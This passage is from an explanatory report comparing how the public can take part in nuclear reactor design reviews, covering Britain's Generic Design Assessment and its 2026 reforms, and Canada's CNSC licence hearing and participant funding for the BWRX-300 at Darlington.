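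The company gives each comment a reference number and sends a copy to the Joint Programme Office. It aims to reply within 30 calendar days. If it can't, it sends a holding response and states when it expects to answer. It also copies its replies to the office, so the regulators have both sides of the exchange. It should also publish relevant comments and answers on its website.

If the company thinks a comment has nothing to do with its design, the regulators decide whether it must still reply. They can redirect comments on energy policy, for example, to the government department responsible.

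The company must answer each comment once. The regulators did not intend the process to encourage "a continuing debate", so a person who finds the answer evasive has to submit a new comment, which the company must also answer. A patient critic could continue an argument for several rounds, at about a month each, though most people would probably give up sooner.

Comments close about four months before the end of both Step 2 and Step 3, so that the regulators have time to use them. If a comment arrives after the Step 2 deadline, the regulators consider it in Step 3.

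### When the Environment Agency consults

The public reads what the company has written during the comments process, and the Environment Agency's provisional views during a consultation. For up to twelve weeks, the agency invites responses from the public, campaign groups, other regulators and government departments, and it may arrange events. After deciding, it publishes a document with its reasons.

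Natural Resources Wales can run its own consultation on a design proposed for Wales. ONR holds no equivalent consultation on its safety findings. If someone raises a concern about the reactor's containment building in the Environment Agency's consultation, the agency forwards it to ONR. The public can therefore formally dispute the draft conclusions on discharges and waste, but not those on the risk of an accident, which is probably what worries most people who live near a reactor.

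Recent reviews of two small modular reactors, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 and Holtec's SMR-300, had only two steps and could not lead to a SoDA, so both ended without a consultation. The public could send comments to GE Vernova Hitachi from December 2024 to August 2025, and to Holtec from August 2024 to November 2025. The reviews finished in December 2025 and March 2026, and the regulators had no later step in which to consider comments that arrived late.

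According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) of new nuclear power stations*, the regulators reported no fundamental shortfalls in either case that would prevent deployment in Great Britain. They qualified these findings. The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300* says that its conclusions are subject to a detailed assessment, which nobody had asked the agency to carry out and which might reveal further problems.

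The agency can reasonably say that it had no approval to consult on. But a company can show investors and foreign governments the sentence about "no fundamental shortfalls" and can easily leave out the qualifications. Since the regulators' conclusion has this commercial value, a short consultation on the draft Step 2 statement seems worthwhile.

### The UK HPR1000, from submission to decision

The UK HPR1000 went through a full review under rules that predate the current three-step process. China General Nuclear Power Corporation, EDF and General Nuclear International submitted the design together, and the regulators began work in January 2017. Preparation took ten months. In November 2017 the technical assessment started and the company opened its comments process. A year later the regulators completed their initial, high-level assessment, and the Environment Agency published a summary of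 its findings.

After more than two years of further assessment, the agency opened its twelve-week consultation in January 2021. By then the comments process had been open for over three years, so an outsider could have read the company's submissions, put questions to it and used the answers in a response to the consultation. The company kept taking comments until September 2021, five months after the consultation closed, so people could also ask it about the agency's preliminary findings.

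The regulators completed the review in January 2022, nine months after the consultation ended. The design received its DAC and SoDA on 7 February, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Active assessments*. Under the ten-year rule, both should remain valid until February 2032.

With approvals like these, the regulators also list any Assessment Findings, which become tasks for the company that eventually builds the reactor. The number of findings is a poor guide to a design's quality, because one might require a routine record and another a substantial study of how to reduce discharges. The list is more useful to residents who later face a proposal to build the reactor, because they can question the operator about each finding, and the regulator has already accepted those questions as fair.

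### The Rolls-Royce reactor

The only design now in Step 3 is the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, a 470-megawatt plant that the company wants to build largely from factory-made modules. The company applied in 2021, and the regulators began their assessment in April 2022. Step 1 took 12 months and Step 2 took 16, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*. When Step 2 ended in July 2024, the regulators had found no fundamental environmental shortfalls and nothing so far that might prevent a SoDA, according to the agency's *GDA Step 2 statement summary on the Rolls-Royce SMR*.

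Step 3 was due to end in December 2026, but the environmental assessment will finish later because its consultation will not open until February 2027, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026). The regulators have not announced a new end date. If the agency took as long to consider the responses as it did for the UK HPR1000, it would make a decision in early 2028. People can send comments to the company until about four months before the decision.

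Meanwhile, in April 2026 the company signed a contract with Great British Energy-Nuclear, a state body, to deliver Britain's first small modular reactors on Anglesey. It also has a contract in the Czech Republic, and a Swedish developer has chosen it as a partner.

This tests the claim that GDA finds faults before anyone commits money. The regulators can point out that the state signed the contract nearly two years after they published their Step 2 findings, so it had independent advice that the fundamentals were sound. They also keep full power to refuse permission. But people who respond to the consultation in 2027 will comment on a reactor that the government has already agreed to buy. If one of them finds a serious environmental problem, fixing it may well mean changing the contract as well as the design. The agency would have avoided this by consulting when its own guidance envisages,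 12 to 15 months into Step 3, which would have been in the second half of 2025.

### The Taskforce and the 2026 reforms

In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to speed up the approval of reactor designs. John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led it. Its final report that November blamed overly complex regulation for part of the UK's relative decline in nuclear power, according to the UK government's *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) says the government has accepted all 47 recommendations. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ministers expect to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time.

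Some of the changes concern who is in charge. ONR becomes the default lead regulator for large projects involving several agencies (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*, 2026). The government also proposes a Commission for Nuclear Regulation. CoRWM, the committee that advises ministers on radioactive waste, has urged caution about a single authority for waste disposal, arguing that ONR and the Environment Agency have complementary expertise and already work closely together.

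The regulators changed GDA in two position statements in May 2026. Step 1 becomes a separate activity that a company can do whenever it chooses, and it does not count towards the regulators' new two-year target for assessing a design. Companies will also have to meet stricter conditions before starting Step 2 or Step 3. The regulators want a stable design and a full set of documents on the first day, because late or changing submissions have slowed them down. This should also help commenters, who would otherwise spend months reading documents that the company is about to replace.

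Other parts of the plan could leave outsiders with less to comment on. Companies can already take advice from the regulators before GDA begins, through early engagement, and the regulators now encourage them to do this alongside Step 1. The comments process opens only with Step 2. If designers and regulators resolve more of their disagreements in early engagement, outsiders will see a more finished design and may never learn what the disagreements were. The regulators could easily fix this by publishing a summary of the advice they gave.

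The second position statement covers the use of foreign regulators' work. The British regulators intend to draw on assessments by trusted counterparts abroad to avoid repeating them, but insist they will still make their own decisions under British law, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). A critic in Anglesey who doubts an American finding may still struggle to get an answer, because the comments process directs questions to the company and the NRC has no duty to explain itself to the British public.

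The regulators plan to replace their guidance on early engagement and GDA with a single framework by spring 2027, and to issue one joint decision on whether a design is acceptable. The right to be consulted now depends on the SoDA. If a joint decision replaces the SoDA, the regulators will have to say what happens to the consultation. They could extend it to ONR's safety findings, filling the largest gap in the present system, or cut it back to save time. In May they said only that they were reviewing public engagement to improve it and make it more flexible and efficient. ONR promised in its corporate plan to strengthen public engagement and to go further as "an exemplar of openness and transparency", but it has not yet said how this would apply to GDA.

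### Should a company answer its own critics?

Under the comments process, a person who suspects a flaw in a reactor has to write to the company that wants to sell it, and that company has an interest in giving a reassuring answer. This can make the process look like a way of keeping the public away from the regulator.

There are sensible reasons for the arrangement. The company's engineers know the design best, and British law makes the company responsible for showing that it is safe. If the regulators answered on its behalf, they would be defending a design they are supposed to judge. The company also has to answer in writing, and specialists who hold its confidential documents can check what it says. It would be foolish to risk a false answer, because it needs the same specialists to trust the rest of its safety case.

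This deals with dishonest answers better than with weak ones. Suppose a retired engineer asks whether a pump would still work in a flooded room, and the company replies that the pump meets the relevant standard. The reply may be true without answering the question. An ONR specialist might notice this and send the company a Regulatory Query, might already be satisfied about the pump, or might not have read the exchange closely. The engineer cannot tell which of these happened, because the rules do not require the regulators to tell commenters what they thought of the company's answer.

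An American intervenor with an admitted contention would eventually get a reasoned ruling on the pump, or a correction from the company. The UK regulators could offer something similar without judges. They already log every exchange and have a graded system for raising problems. For each substantive comment, they could publish one line on whether they accepted the company's answer, raised their own query or left the matter for the site stage. This would take some of their specialists' time, but far less than a hearing. Without it, the public has to take the claim that comments inform the assessment largely on trust.

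### Should ministers choose the designs?

A GDA can begin only if a minister asks for it, so the government controls access to the review. The government is also a customer for one of the designs, through Great British Energy-Nuclear, and has made clear that it wants quicker approvals. People who think Britain should build a different reactor, or none, cannot discuss that with anyone in GDA.

The regulators defend this by saying that choosing between technologies is a political decision. Voters can remove ministers but not nuclear inspectors. A regulator that chose which designs to assess would also have a stake in their success. ONR and the Environment Agency have a limited number of specialists, so somebody has to stop them from spending years on a design that nobody has the means to build.

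This is a good defence of the regulators, but it doesn't help people who wanted a say in which design was chosen. ONR assesses whether a design is acceptable and does not rank it against its rivals. An objector can argue in GDA that the Rolls-Royce reactor should produce less waste, but cannot usefully argue that the country should have chosen Holtec's instead. That argument is for ministers and Parliament, and the department's screening of applications gives the public no formal place to make it.

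Ministers' control is also incomplete, because they decide who may have a voluntary review, but a company they turn away can still apply directly for a site licence. A company that did so would bypass the GDA comments process and the Environment Agency's consultation on the generic design, so the public could lose more than the company would.

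## The case for public hearings with funded participants: Canada

In Britain, the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, went through its two-step review without a public consultation, and people who doubted the design had to write to the company. In Canada, critics of the same reactor spoke to the commissioners who would decide whether Ontario Power Generation (OPG), an electricity company, could build one on the shore of Lake Ontario. The commissioners could then ask OPG's engineers to reply. The regulator had given several of the critics money to prepare.

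### Why supporters want open hearings and funding

Supporters of this system argue that people who may have to live near a reactor should be able to address the decision-makers in public, and that they need money to do it well. The regulator, the CNSC, also argues that the public often lacks the resources to take part, and that intervenors often bring public concerns to the Commission's attention. Commissioners can question an intervenor, the company and the CNSC staff in turn about the same report. If the company responded to a question about a flooded pump by citing a standard, a commissioner might notice that it had not answered the question and ask again.

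Some funded groups want more than a chance to speak. Curve Lake First Nation told the Commission that consultation takes place "under the rules and timelines dictated by the proponents and by regulators", and asked for a two-way dialogue with lasting accountability. It and three neighbouring First Nations also complained that the funding deadlines left too little time to find suitable support. This is a criticism of how the programme works, but it also supports the case for having one, since the deadlines would hardly matter if outside experts made no difference.

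### From notice to record of decision

The Nuclear Safety and Control Act of 1997 requires the Commission to be satisfied, before it grants a licence, that the applicant is qualified and will make adequate provision for health, safety, the environment, national security and Canada's international obligations. A plant needs separate licences for site preparation, construction, operation and decommissioning, so a hearing about construction does not decide whether the reactor may operate.

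Under the CNSC's rules, the 60-day public notice must describe the matter and explain how to intervene. The applicant and the staff can add to their filed documents until a week before the hearing. Anyone who wants to intervene must explain their interest or expertise, say whether they want to speak or only write, and attach their full submission.

A hearing can have two parts, weeks or months apart. The applicant and the staff appear at both. Intervenors appear only at the second and must file their submissions at least 30 days before it, so they can watch the commissioners question the applicant before they finish writing. At Darlington, the site of OPG's proposed reactor, the first part took place on 2 October 2024 and intervenors had until 4 November to file.

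Nobody has a right to cross-examine, and the commissioners do much of the questioning. At Darlington they would take an objection from a submission, ask OPG or the reactor's designer to respond, and ask the staff whether they agreed. Unlike an American intervenor with an admitted contention, a Canadian one has no right to a ruling on an objection, and depends on a commissioner finding it interesting enough to pursue.

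The rules only require the Commission to send participants a copy of its decision, but in major cases it does much more. The Darlington decision is 115 pages long, names many of the people who raised each objection, and cites the transcript pages where the company and the staff answered. Readers can therefore check whether the Commission summarised an exchange fairly, which they cannot do when a regulator reports only that it "considered" the comments.

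An objector who loses has few options within the system. The rules let people appeal certain decisions to the Commission or ask it to rehear them, including refusals and licence conditions, but not the grant of a licence. The Commission can reopen any decision on its own initiative, but otherwise the objector must go to court.

### Who gets the money, and what they owe

Parliament authorised the Participant Funding Program (PFP) in its 2010 budget law, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) started it in 2011. The CNSC offers funding for particular cases or subjects, and sets each amount based on factors such as the project's size, the level of public interest and the number of Indigenous groups the project may affect. The CNSC's *PFP funding opportunities* lists offers since 2021 ranging from a few thousand Canadian dollars to $404,723, the maximum for reviewing a uranium mining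 project's draft environmental statement.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Participant Funding Program Guide* explains the rules. Individuals, Indigenous groups and not-for-profit organisations can apply if they meet at least one of these conditions:

- they have a direct local interest, such as a home near the project;
- they hold relevant Indigenous or community knowledge;
- the project may affect their Indigenous or treaty rights;
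- they have information that would add something to the case.

Businesses cannot apply for funding, nor can anyone who works for the applicant or has a direct commercial interest in the project. Non-Indigenous governments are also ineligible.

The funding is for "new, distinctive and relevant" information that helps people understand a project's likely effects. This gives the CNSC a reason not to pay ten groups to make the same point and encourages applicants with similar plans to work together. But this test is hard to apply fairly in advance, because nobody knows what a consultant will find in a safety analysis until the consultant has read it.

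For each project, the CNSC appoints a committee of at least three outsiders with relevant expertise and no stake in the outcome. The committee assesses the applications and recommends awards. CNSC management makes the final decision, normally within 45 working days of the deadline, and explains it to unsuccessful applicants.

An award can cover professional fees, travel, honoraria for people such as Elders, and administrative costs. A group can use it for legal advice but not legal representation. The programme doesn't pay salaries or replace lost income, so a volunteer who takes a week off work to attend a hearing must absorb any lost pay.

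In return, recipients must read the main documents from the company and the staff, and take part in the proceeding. If the recipient is a not-for-profit organisation, one person must accept legal responsibility for meeting the terms. The CNSC pays once the recipient has done the work and sent in a financial report, though it can advance up to half the award to someone who could not otherwise start. These conditions protect the money from misuse, but a small group may have to pay an engineer several thousand dollars and wait months to be reimbursed.

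It is unclear whether OPG or taxpayers ultimately paid for the consultants used by OPG's critics. Canadian law makes applicants pay fees towards the regulator's costs, and OPG had paid its fees in full by the time of the Darlington decision, but the guide does not say whether those fees also cover participants' awards.

### The Darlington awards

OPG already runs four large reactors at Darlington, about ten kilometres east of Oshawa. In October 2022 it applied for a licence to construct a BWRX-300, a 327-megawatt reactor, on the eastern part of the site. A year later the CNSC offered up to $150,000 to people who wanted to review the application and take part in a hearing.

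Eleven applicants asked for a total of $299,016.98, about twice that amount, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Participant Funding Program decision*. The review committee could recommend exceeding the limit if the applications were good enough. The CNSC approved up to $191,863.98, 64 per cent of what the applicants had asked for.

| Recipient | Maximum award | Part in the licence hearing |
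|---|---|---|
| Mississaugas of Scugog Island First Nation | $26,099.58 | Spoke |
| Hiawatha First Nation | $26,015.88 | Spoke |
| Northwatch | $23,033.00 | Spoke |
| Saugeen Ojibway Nation | $22,975.80 | Spoke |
| Métis Nation of Ontario | $19,140.00 | Wrote |
| Canadian Environmental Law Association | $17,800.00 | Spoke, jointly with two other groups |
| Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility | $17,020.00 | Spoke, jointly with a company, Prolet Inc. |
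| Curve Lake First Nation | $15,779.72 | Spoke |
| Nuclear Transparency Project | $13,250.00 | Wrote |
| Chippewas of Georgina Island First Nation | $7,750.00 | Did not intervene |
| Paul Sedran | $3,000.00 | Spoke, for RESD Inc. |

Every applicant received some funding, and 61 per cent of the money went to Indigenous recipients. This was the project's third round of funding in about two years. The CNSC had offered $150,000 in 2022 for reviewing the environmental documents, and $100,000 in 2023 for a separate hearing on whether an old environmental assessment still applied.

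The smallest award, of up to $3,000, went to Paul Sedran, who analysed how flowing fluid might make the tubes in the reactor's condenser vibrate. OPG gave him technical information. At the hearing, OPG said that it and the designer had considered such vibration, and that a detailed calculation would follow once they had finished the design. With this funding, an outsider questioned the company in public about a specific engineering problem and learned when to expect a full answer.

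### Who came to the hearing

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission announced the licence hearing in June 2024. The first part took place online, and the second lasted five days in January 2025 at a convention centre in Ajax, Ontario. Anyone could watch the webcast. Six commissioners heard the case and received 85 interventions, 32 of which included an oral presentation, according to the Commission's *Record of Decision DEC 24-H3* (2025).

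Many of the 85 intervenors supported the project or stood to gain from it. They included Aecon, which was going to build the plant, and AtkinsRéalis, its architect and engineer, as well as trade unions, chambers of commerce and nuclear suppliers. The rules allow these organisations to intervene because they have an interest in the matter. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much opposition there was or how much scrutiny the design received.

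Some intervenors wanted to discuss whether the plant made economic sense, or whether Ontario should rely on nuclear power at all. The Commission replied that it has no economic mandate and that the province decides energy policy. Critics of nuclear power face the same limit in Britain and the United States, but in Canada they can at least present these arguments to the commissioners, even though the arguments are out of scope.

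### What the critics said about the reactor

The most revealing technical exchange was about how the reactor shuts down. Canadian standards expect a reactor to have two independent means of shutdown. The BWRX-300 stops its chain reaction by driving neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. It can move these rods in two ways, with stored hydraulic energy or with battery-powered motors.

Sunil Nijhawan, the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility and the Canadian Environmental Law Association were among those who questioned whether these two systems were independent. OPG replied that either one would still work if the other failed, and that the reactor has almost twice as many rods as it needs. The commissioners asked the staff, who said that the two means of shutdown were not fully independent because they share the same rods. The staff added that both mechanisms were very unlikely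 to fail, and that a team was deciding whether the design could qualify under rules for alternative approaches.

The critics didn't get a ruling on this point, but the regulator's specialists had agreed in public with the factual part of their objection. The staff may well have noticed the problem first. But anyone following the case now knows that it exists and that OPG must give the staff more information about it before laying the reactor building's foundation.

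A broader complaint was that the design was too unfinished to license. The Commission answered that the regulations require sufficient information at the construction stage, not a complete design. OPG said that its standard plant design was 95 per cent complete, and the staff said that regulators elsewhere typically issue construction licences at about 30 per cent. But a company can complete most of a design well before it has shown that the plant is safe. OPG still had to give the staff a detailed analysis of severe accidents and an explanation of why the main control room would not be built to withstand the design earthquake.

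The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility and Prolet also objected that the spent fuel pool, which sits directly above the reactor, might be vulnerable to an aircraft crash. OPG said the area was highly protected. The staff pointed out that OPG still had to submit an analysis showing that the building could withstand such threats. The analysis was due in June 2025, after the Commission's decision.

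On other points, officials at the hearing corrected or answered the critics. The coalition and Prolet said the American regulator had not licensed a BWRX-300 because the design was incomplete. The staff replied that the regulator had not yet received an application to build one. Another intervenor cited a 2015 doctoral thesis that called the site's earthquake assessments inadequate. A specialist from Natural Resources Canada, a federal department, explained why large regional earthquakes mattered more to the assessment than the site's local features. The commissioners would have found it harder to judge either claim from letters alone.

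### Questions that outlast the hearing

The Commission issued the licence on 4 April 2025. It lasts until March 2035 and lets OPG build one reactor and test it without fuel. To operate the reactor, OPG will need another licence, which the Commission will have to consider in another hearing process.

Construction has three hold points. OPG needs permission before it lays the foundation of the reactor building, before it installs the reactor pressure vessel, and before it starts full-scale testing without fuel. At each point it must give the staff the evidence it promised. The outstanding questions about shutdown and the aircraft crash both belong to the first.

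The Commission delegated the power to lift all three to a senior CNSC official, who can do so without a further hearing. The staff promised to announce each decision with links to supporting documents, and to release other documents on request unless they are confidential. A group may therefore receive money to study a problem and raise it in public, but have no formal part in judging the company's answer.

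The practical case for this is that commissioners cannot reconvene every time an engineer submits a calculation, and a hold point still stops the company from building on top of an unresolved problem. Critics can also return at the operating stage, but by then the plant will exist and any change will be expensive. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing OPG's evidence before each hold point and taking written comments for a few weeks, at least from the people who raised the question.

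### The separate duty to consult Indigenous peoples

The law requires more than a hearing for Indigenous peoples with rights in the area. Section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 protects their existing rights. When the state knows that such a right may exist and is considering an action that could harm it, the state has a duty to consult the people concerned and, where appropriate, to accommodate them. The Commission acts for the state here and cannot issue a licence until it is satisfied that the state has met this duty.

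The Darlington site lies within the territory of the Williams Treaties First Nations. Four of them, the Michi Saagiig Nations of Alderville, Curve Lake, Hiawatha and Scugog Island, took part in the licence hearing. They objected that the CNSC had treated them as stakeholders rather than rights holders. They also said CNSC staff had assessed the project's impact on those rights using their own method and timetable, before the Nations could complete studies of Indigenous knowledge and of the cumulative effects of nuclear plants in their territory.

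The CNSC paid for some of this consultation separately. It awarded up to $106,490.25 to three of the four Nations for extra meetings with its staff about the application and its effects on their rights. That sum is a little over half the total originally awarded. Such meetings are private discussions with the people who advise the Commission, and may influence a licensing decision more than a presentation at the hearing. OPG also funded regular engagement with all four Nations through agreements with them.

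The Mississaugas of Scugog Island First Nation, a critic of OPG, wanted independent experts to compare OPG's storage of used fuel with practice abroad. OPG paid for the review and the First Nation chose the firm, which found that OPG met or exceeded industry best practice. The First Nation had more reason to trust this finding than if OPG had chosen the firm.

Canadian law also requires the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission to interpret its duty in light of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which calls for free, prior and informed consent. Following a 2025 Federal Court judgment in a case involving Kebaowek First Nation, the Commission treated this as a right to a robust process aimed at agreement, not as a veto. It therefore changed the hearing so that the Michi Saagiig Nations spoke first and had extra time. An Elder opened and closed the proceedings,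 and the commissioners sat at the same level as the participants, roughly in a circle.

The Nations also obtained a change to the licence. They had asked for a way to hold OPG to its promises, and the Commission adopted a condition, proposed by the staff, that requires the company to keep engaging with Indigenous peoples throughout construction. The Commission also directed the staff to set up a working group with OPG and the four Nations, and to report back every year on progress. The Nations and OPG had jointly drafted stronger wording for how the staff would check compliance, but the Commission left the staff to settle the final text with them.

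The chief of the Mississaugas of Scugog Island said that these measures still gave the Nations no authority to decide or to give consent. Hiawatha First Nation objected to the whole arrangement, telling the commissioners, "No longer can the Crown be the judge of what it considers adequate consultation." The Commission judges consultation by its own staff, and here it found that they had acted in good faith. In support of that finding, the staff had asked whether the Nations wanted to delay the review so that the studies could start, and the Nations had either not asked for a delay or said they were comfortable with the studies going on alongside the review. But a court is a more convincing judge of whether the state has done its duty, and going to court costs more than the PFP provides.

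### Small awards against large teams

Twenty people represented OPG at the hearing, including two from the reactor's designer, and more than 40 CNSC staff also appeared. The average award to an intervenor was about $17,400, which would pay for about seven advisers at the $2,500 each used in the CNSC guide's example budget. The eleven awards together came to about 0.1% of the $167 million that OPG had to guarantee just for clearing the site if it abandoned the project before loading fuel.

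Defenders of the programme can reply that intervenors don't need to match the company's resources, because OPG has to show that the whole plant is safe and a critic only needs to find one flaw in its argument. The dispute over the control rods shows how a small group can do this by reading carefully. This works best where the flaw is visible in the documents. If finding it would take an independent computer model of an accident, $17,000 will probably not be enough, and the critic will have to rely on the staff's model.

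Larger awards for fewer subjects might help. The CNSC already publishes a list of topics on which it would like outside research. For a new design, it could fund one substantial independent study, chosen with the intervenors, in addition to the smaller awards. It would have to offer the money early enough for the study to be finished before the hearing.

### A regulator that pays its own critics

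The Darlington hearing gives some support for paying groups to take part in reviews of projects they oppose. For less than $200,000, the public and the decision-makers heard funded critics question the company about issues that the regulator's staff also considered unresolved. Some people will object to a regulator providing such funding, and the United States Congress forbids the country's nuclear regulator to do so, reasoning that the agency's staff already protect the public.

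Nothing in the Darlington awards supports the opposite worry, held by critics of the regulator, that it will favour polite or harmless applicants for funding. Recipients must take part in the proceeding to be paid, but they don't have to support the licence. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility received $17,020 to review the application (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, *PFP 2023-DNNP-01*) and then criticised the design on several points.

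The structure still allows favouritism. The CNSC appoints the members of the review committee, its management makes the final decision, and the word "distinctive" could be used to exclude almost any applicant. A group that expects to apply again next year may also hesitate to criticise the regulator, even if nobody has ever punished it for doing so. The CNSC could deal with much of this by letting the committee decide, or by publishing the committee's recommendations next to the awards so that readers could see any differences.

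### Why refusals are rare

Commission hearings rarely end in refusal. At Darlington the Commission accepted all the staff's main recommendations: to issue the licence for ten years, to accept OPG's financial guarantee, to use the three hold points and to delegate control of them. It also found, as the staff had advised, that the state had met its duty to consult. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether the hearing could have changed the decision.

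The CNSC's defenders would say that a refusal would mean something had gone wrong before the hearing. By then the staff had been reviewing the application for nearly two years, and a company that learns its case is weak has good reason to fix it or wait. As with the British approvals, it is impossible to tell from the licences alone whether the scrutiny worked.

Intervenors at Darlington seem to have had most effect on the staff, before the Commission decided anything. The condition on Indigenous engagement came about this way. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation also asked for a condition that all radioactive waste stay on the site, permanently if Canada found no other solution. The staff rejected this because no fuel would be present during construction, but agreed to check that OPG kept the promises it had made to the Nation in a letter of November 2024. The local municipality asked for formal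 notice of future hearings, and the staff agreed to arrange it.

These results were modest, and none of them threatened the project. People who came to Ajax had a much better chance of getting a specific promise in writing, or a public answer to a technical question, than of stopping the reactor.

### Rules and funding in 2025 and 2026

As of June 2026, the CNSC's Rules of Procedure, which govern its hearings, had not changed since 2007.

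Some funding offers have grown. In 2025 the CNSC offered up to $250,000 for participation in OPG's application to refurbish its Pickering power station, compared with the $150,000 it first offered for the Darlington licence. It also offered $300,000 for reviews of its annual reports on existing nuclear sites and activities, up from a total of $257,500 in separate offers for the previous year's reports. The money therefore helps outsiders follow a plant after approval as well as before it.

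The standard for Indigenous consultation is changing faster. At the Darlington hearing, the chief of the Mississaugas of Scugog Island pointed out that the CNSC's guidance to companies on Indigenous engagement did not mention the UN Declaration, and asked how anyone could follow a standard that the guidance left out. The CNSC had committed to start consulting on a revision in 2024–25, and the Commission made that commitment binding on its staff when it issued the licence. The Nations' criticism may therefore affect how companies approach Indigenous peoples at other Canadian nuclear sites.

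## Whether outside comments and interventions change safety findings

At Darlington, critics got public answers to technical questions, and First Nations obtained a licence condition on engagement during construction. Neither result shows that outsiders make a reactor safer, and supporters of the three countries' procedures disagree about whether they do. Supporters of American hearings think opponents find errors that the regulator has missed. Supporters of Canada's funding for participants think outsiders would find more errors if someone paid for their experts. British regulators invite comments but rely mainly on their own specialists to find faults.

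Public participation in an approval can have four effects. Outsiders can get the design changed, for instance by persuading the company to fit a better filter. They can obtain a new licence condition or other instruction about how the company must build or run the plant. They can make the regulator explain its decision better. Taking part can also make them trust the regulator more or less. Defenders of public participation often switch between these effects without saying so, but better explanations and greater trust do not in themselves make the reactor safer.

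Most of the British evidence concerns environmental findings, because ONR does not consult on its own.

### The consultation on Hitachi-GE's reactor

Hitachi-GE submitted the UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor, for GDA in 2013. The Environment Agency hired a consultancy, Icarus Collective, to write *Evaluation of the consultation and engagement on the Generic Design Assessment* (2018), which judges how well the agency had involved the public.

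Icarus had a budget of about 22 days' work, spread over three and a half years. It observed a national workshop in January 2017 and studied feedback sheets from the workshop and an event in Thornbury, near a proposed site at Oldbury in Gloucestershire. It also interviewed eight people who had attended events and 12 of the regulators' staff. This was enough to learn what the people involved thought, but not to trace each comment through the assessment.

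Hitachi-GE received 83 comments between January 2014 and August 2017, fewer than two a month. The agency's twelve-week consultation drew 35 responses. Before the agency published its decision, Icarus judged that these comments and responses were unlikely to change the assessments or the preliminary conclusions. It based this forecast largely on what the regulators' assessors said. One agency official told Icarus that consultation responses had "initiated changes" on a few occasions, though Icarus gives no examples. The official thought that was still good value.

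It gives three reasons for its forecast. One is that the agency had carried out a long, expert assessment and was confident in its conclusions. That may mean there was little left to find, or that the agency was no longer very open to persuasion. It is hard to tell which, because the agency consulted only after reaching a preliminary view. Under government guidance, departments should consult while plans are still at a formative stage, and some assessors thought consultation at a different stage might have helped them more. But if the agency had consulted before its assessment, people would have had no findings to dispute.

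Another reason is that many people raised subjects outside the agency's consultation. They asked about traffic, house prices, energy policy and, very often, accidents. The first three have little to do with a generic design. Accidents are highly relevant to it, and comments about them counted as off the subject only because accidents were ONR's responsibility rather than the agency's. One person at Thornbury remarked that it looked strange for ONR not to consult.

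The third reason is that useful comments on a reactor design take expertise and time, which most outsiders lacked and could not afford to buy. The consultation had 16 questions, mostly technical, and people at the national workshop found the main document very dense. When communications staff tried to replace "aqueous" and "gaseous" with "water" and "gas", the technical assessors objected. A participant from a campaign group said such groups had become poorer since the 2008 recession and struggled to find the resources to respond. The participant's group would answer the consultation, but could not challenge the technical detail in the way it wanted.

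About 40 people came to the national workshop in Birmingham, very few of them from campaign groups. Icarus thought the poor turnout might be partly due to the agency's decision not to pay anyone's travel expenses.

The regulators also kept no formal notes at the local events. They told people to put their points in writing, and said that nothing raised there needed to go into the decision. That may be true, but without notes nobody can check it now. A good technical point made only in conversation would have been lost unless an official remembered it.

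### Better explanations and trust

The regulators had already tried to make GDA easier to understand. In 2014 and 2015 the Environment Agency and Sciencewise, a publicly funded programme for discussing science with the public, paid for a guided dialogue with a sample of ordinary people. Icarus, which also evaluated that project, lists the three questions put to participants: how they wanted to be involved in GDA, what they needed to know, and what would give them more confidence in the regulators. Nobody asked them to look for faults in a reactor, so the dialogue could change the procedure but not a safety finding.

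It did change the procedure somewhat. At a workshop in August 2015, the regulators agreed to concentrate on people within 25 miles of proposed sites, use more diagrams, consider social media, continue face-to-face meetings, and explain better how GDA fits in with later decisions. They largely did so for the Hitachi-GE consultation, with mixed results. Officials and participants thought the diagrams could have been clearer. On Anglesey, one of the proposed sites, the regulators relied too much on social media and missed many older residents.

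Much of the discussion in 2017 was still outside the scope of GDA. Some participants were confused about what the agency was asking, and a better diagram can help them. It would not help those who understood the question but chose to talk about nuclear power anyway, as some may have done because there were few other consultations on it at the time.

The evidence on trust is also mixed. Most officials Icarus interviewed thought that meeting people built confidence, but one assessor suspected that the events had done harm because local people wanted information about their own site and did not get it. Some participants praised the speakers, while another called consultation "window dressing". On the feedback sheets from Thornbury, roughly as many people were confident that the agency would take account of comments as were not. Hitachi-GE sent staff to answer questions about the design, and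 their presence made some people doubt that the regulators were independent.

Icarus concluded that engagement improved openness and relationships more than it improved the assessments, and on balance supported continuing it. That seems fair, but the evidence that engagement increased trust is rather weak. Icarus did not measure the same people's trust before and after the events, and the people who chose to attend were hardly typical of the public.

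### What happened to the responses on the UK HPR1000

The next full assessment, of the Chinese-designed UK HPR1000, can be examined more closely because the Environment Agency published a reply to the points in each consultation response. The replies are in an appendix to its decision document, *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2022). The company received 73 comments in just under four years. About 100 people attended the online events, and the consultation drew 52 responses, some of them blank or duplicates.

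In its replies to comments on management systems, radioactive waste, discharges and the techniques for limiting them, the agency explained its findings, corrected misunderstandings and sometimes described further checks. It did not report changing a finding because of a comment in any of these replies.

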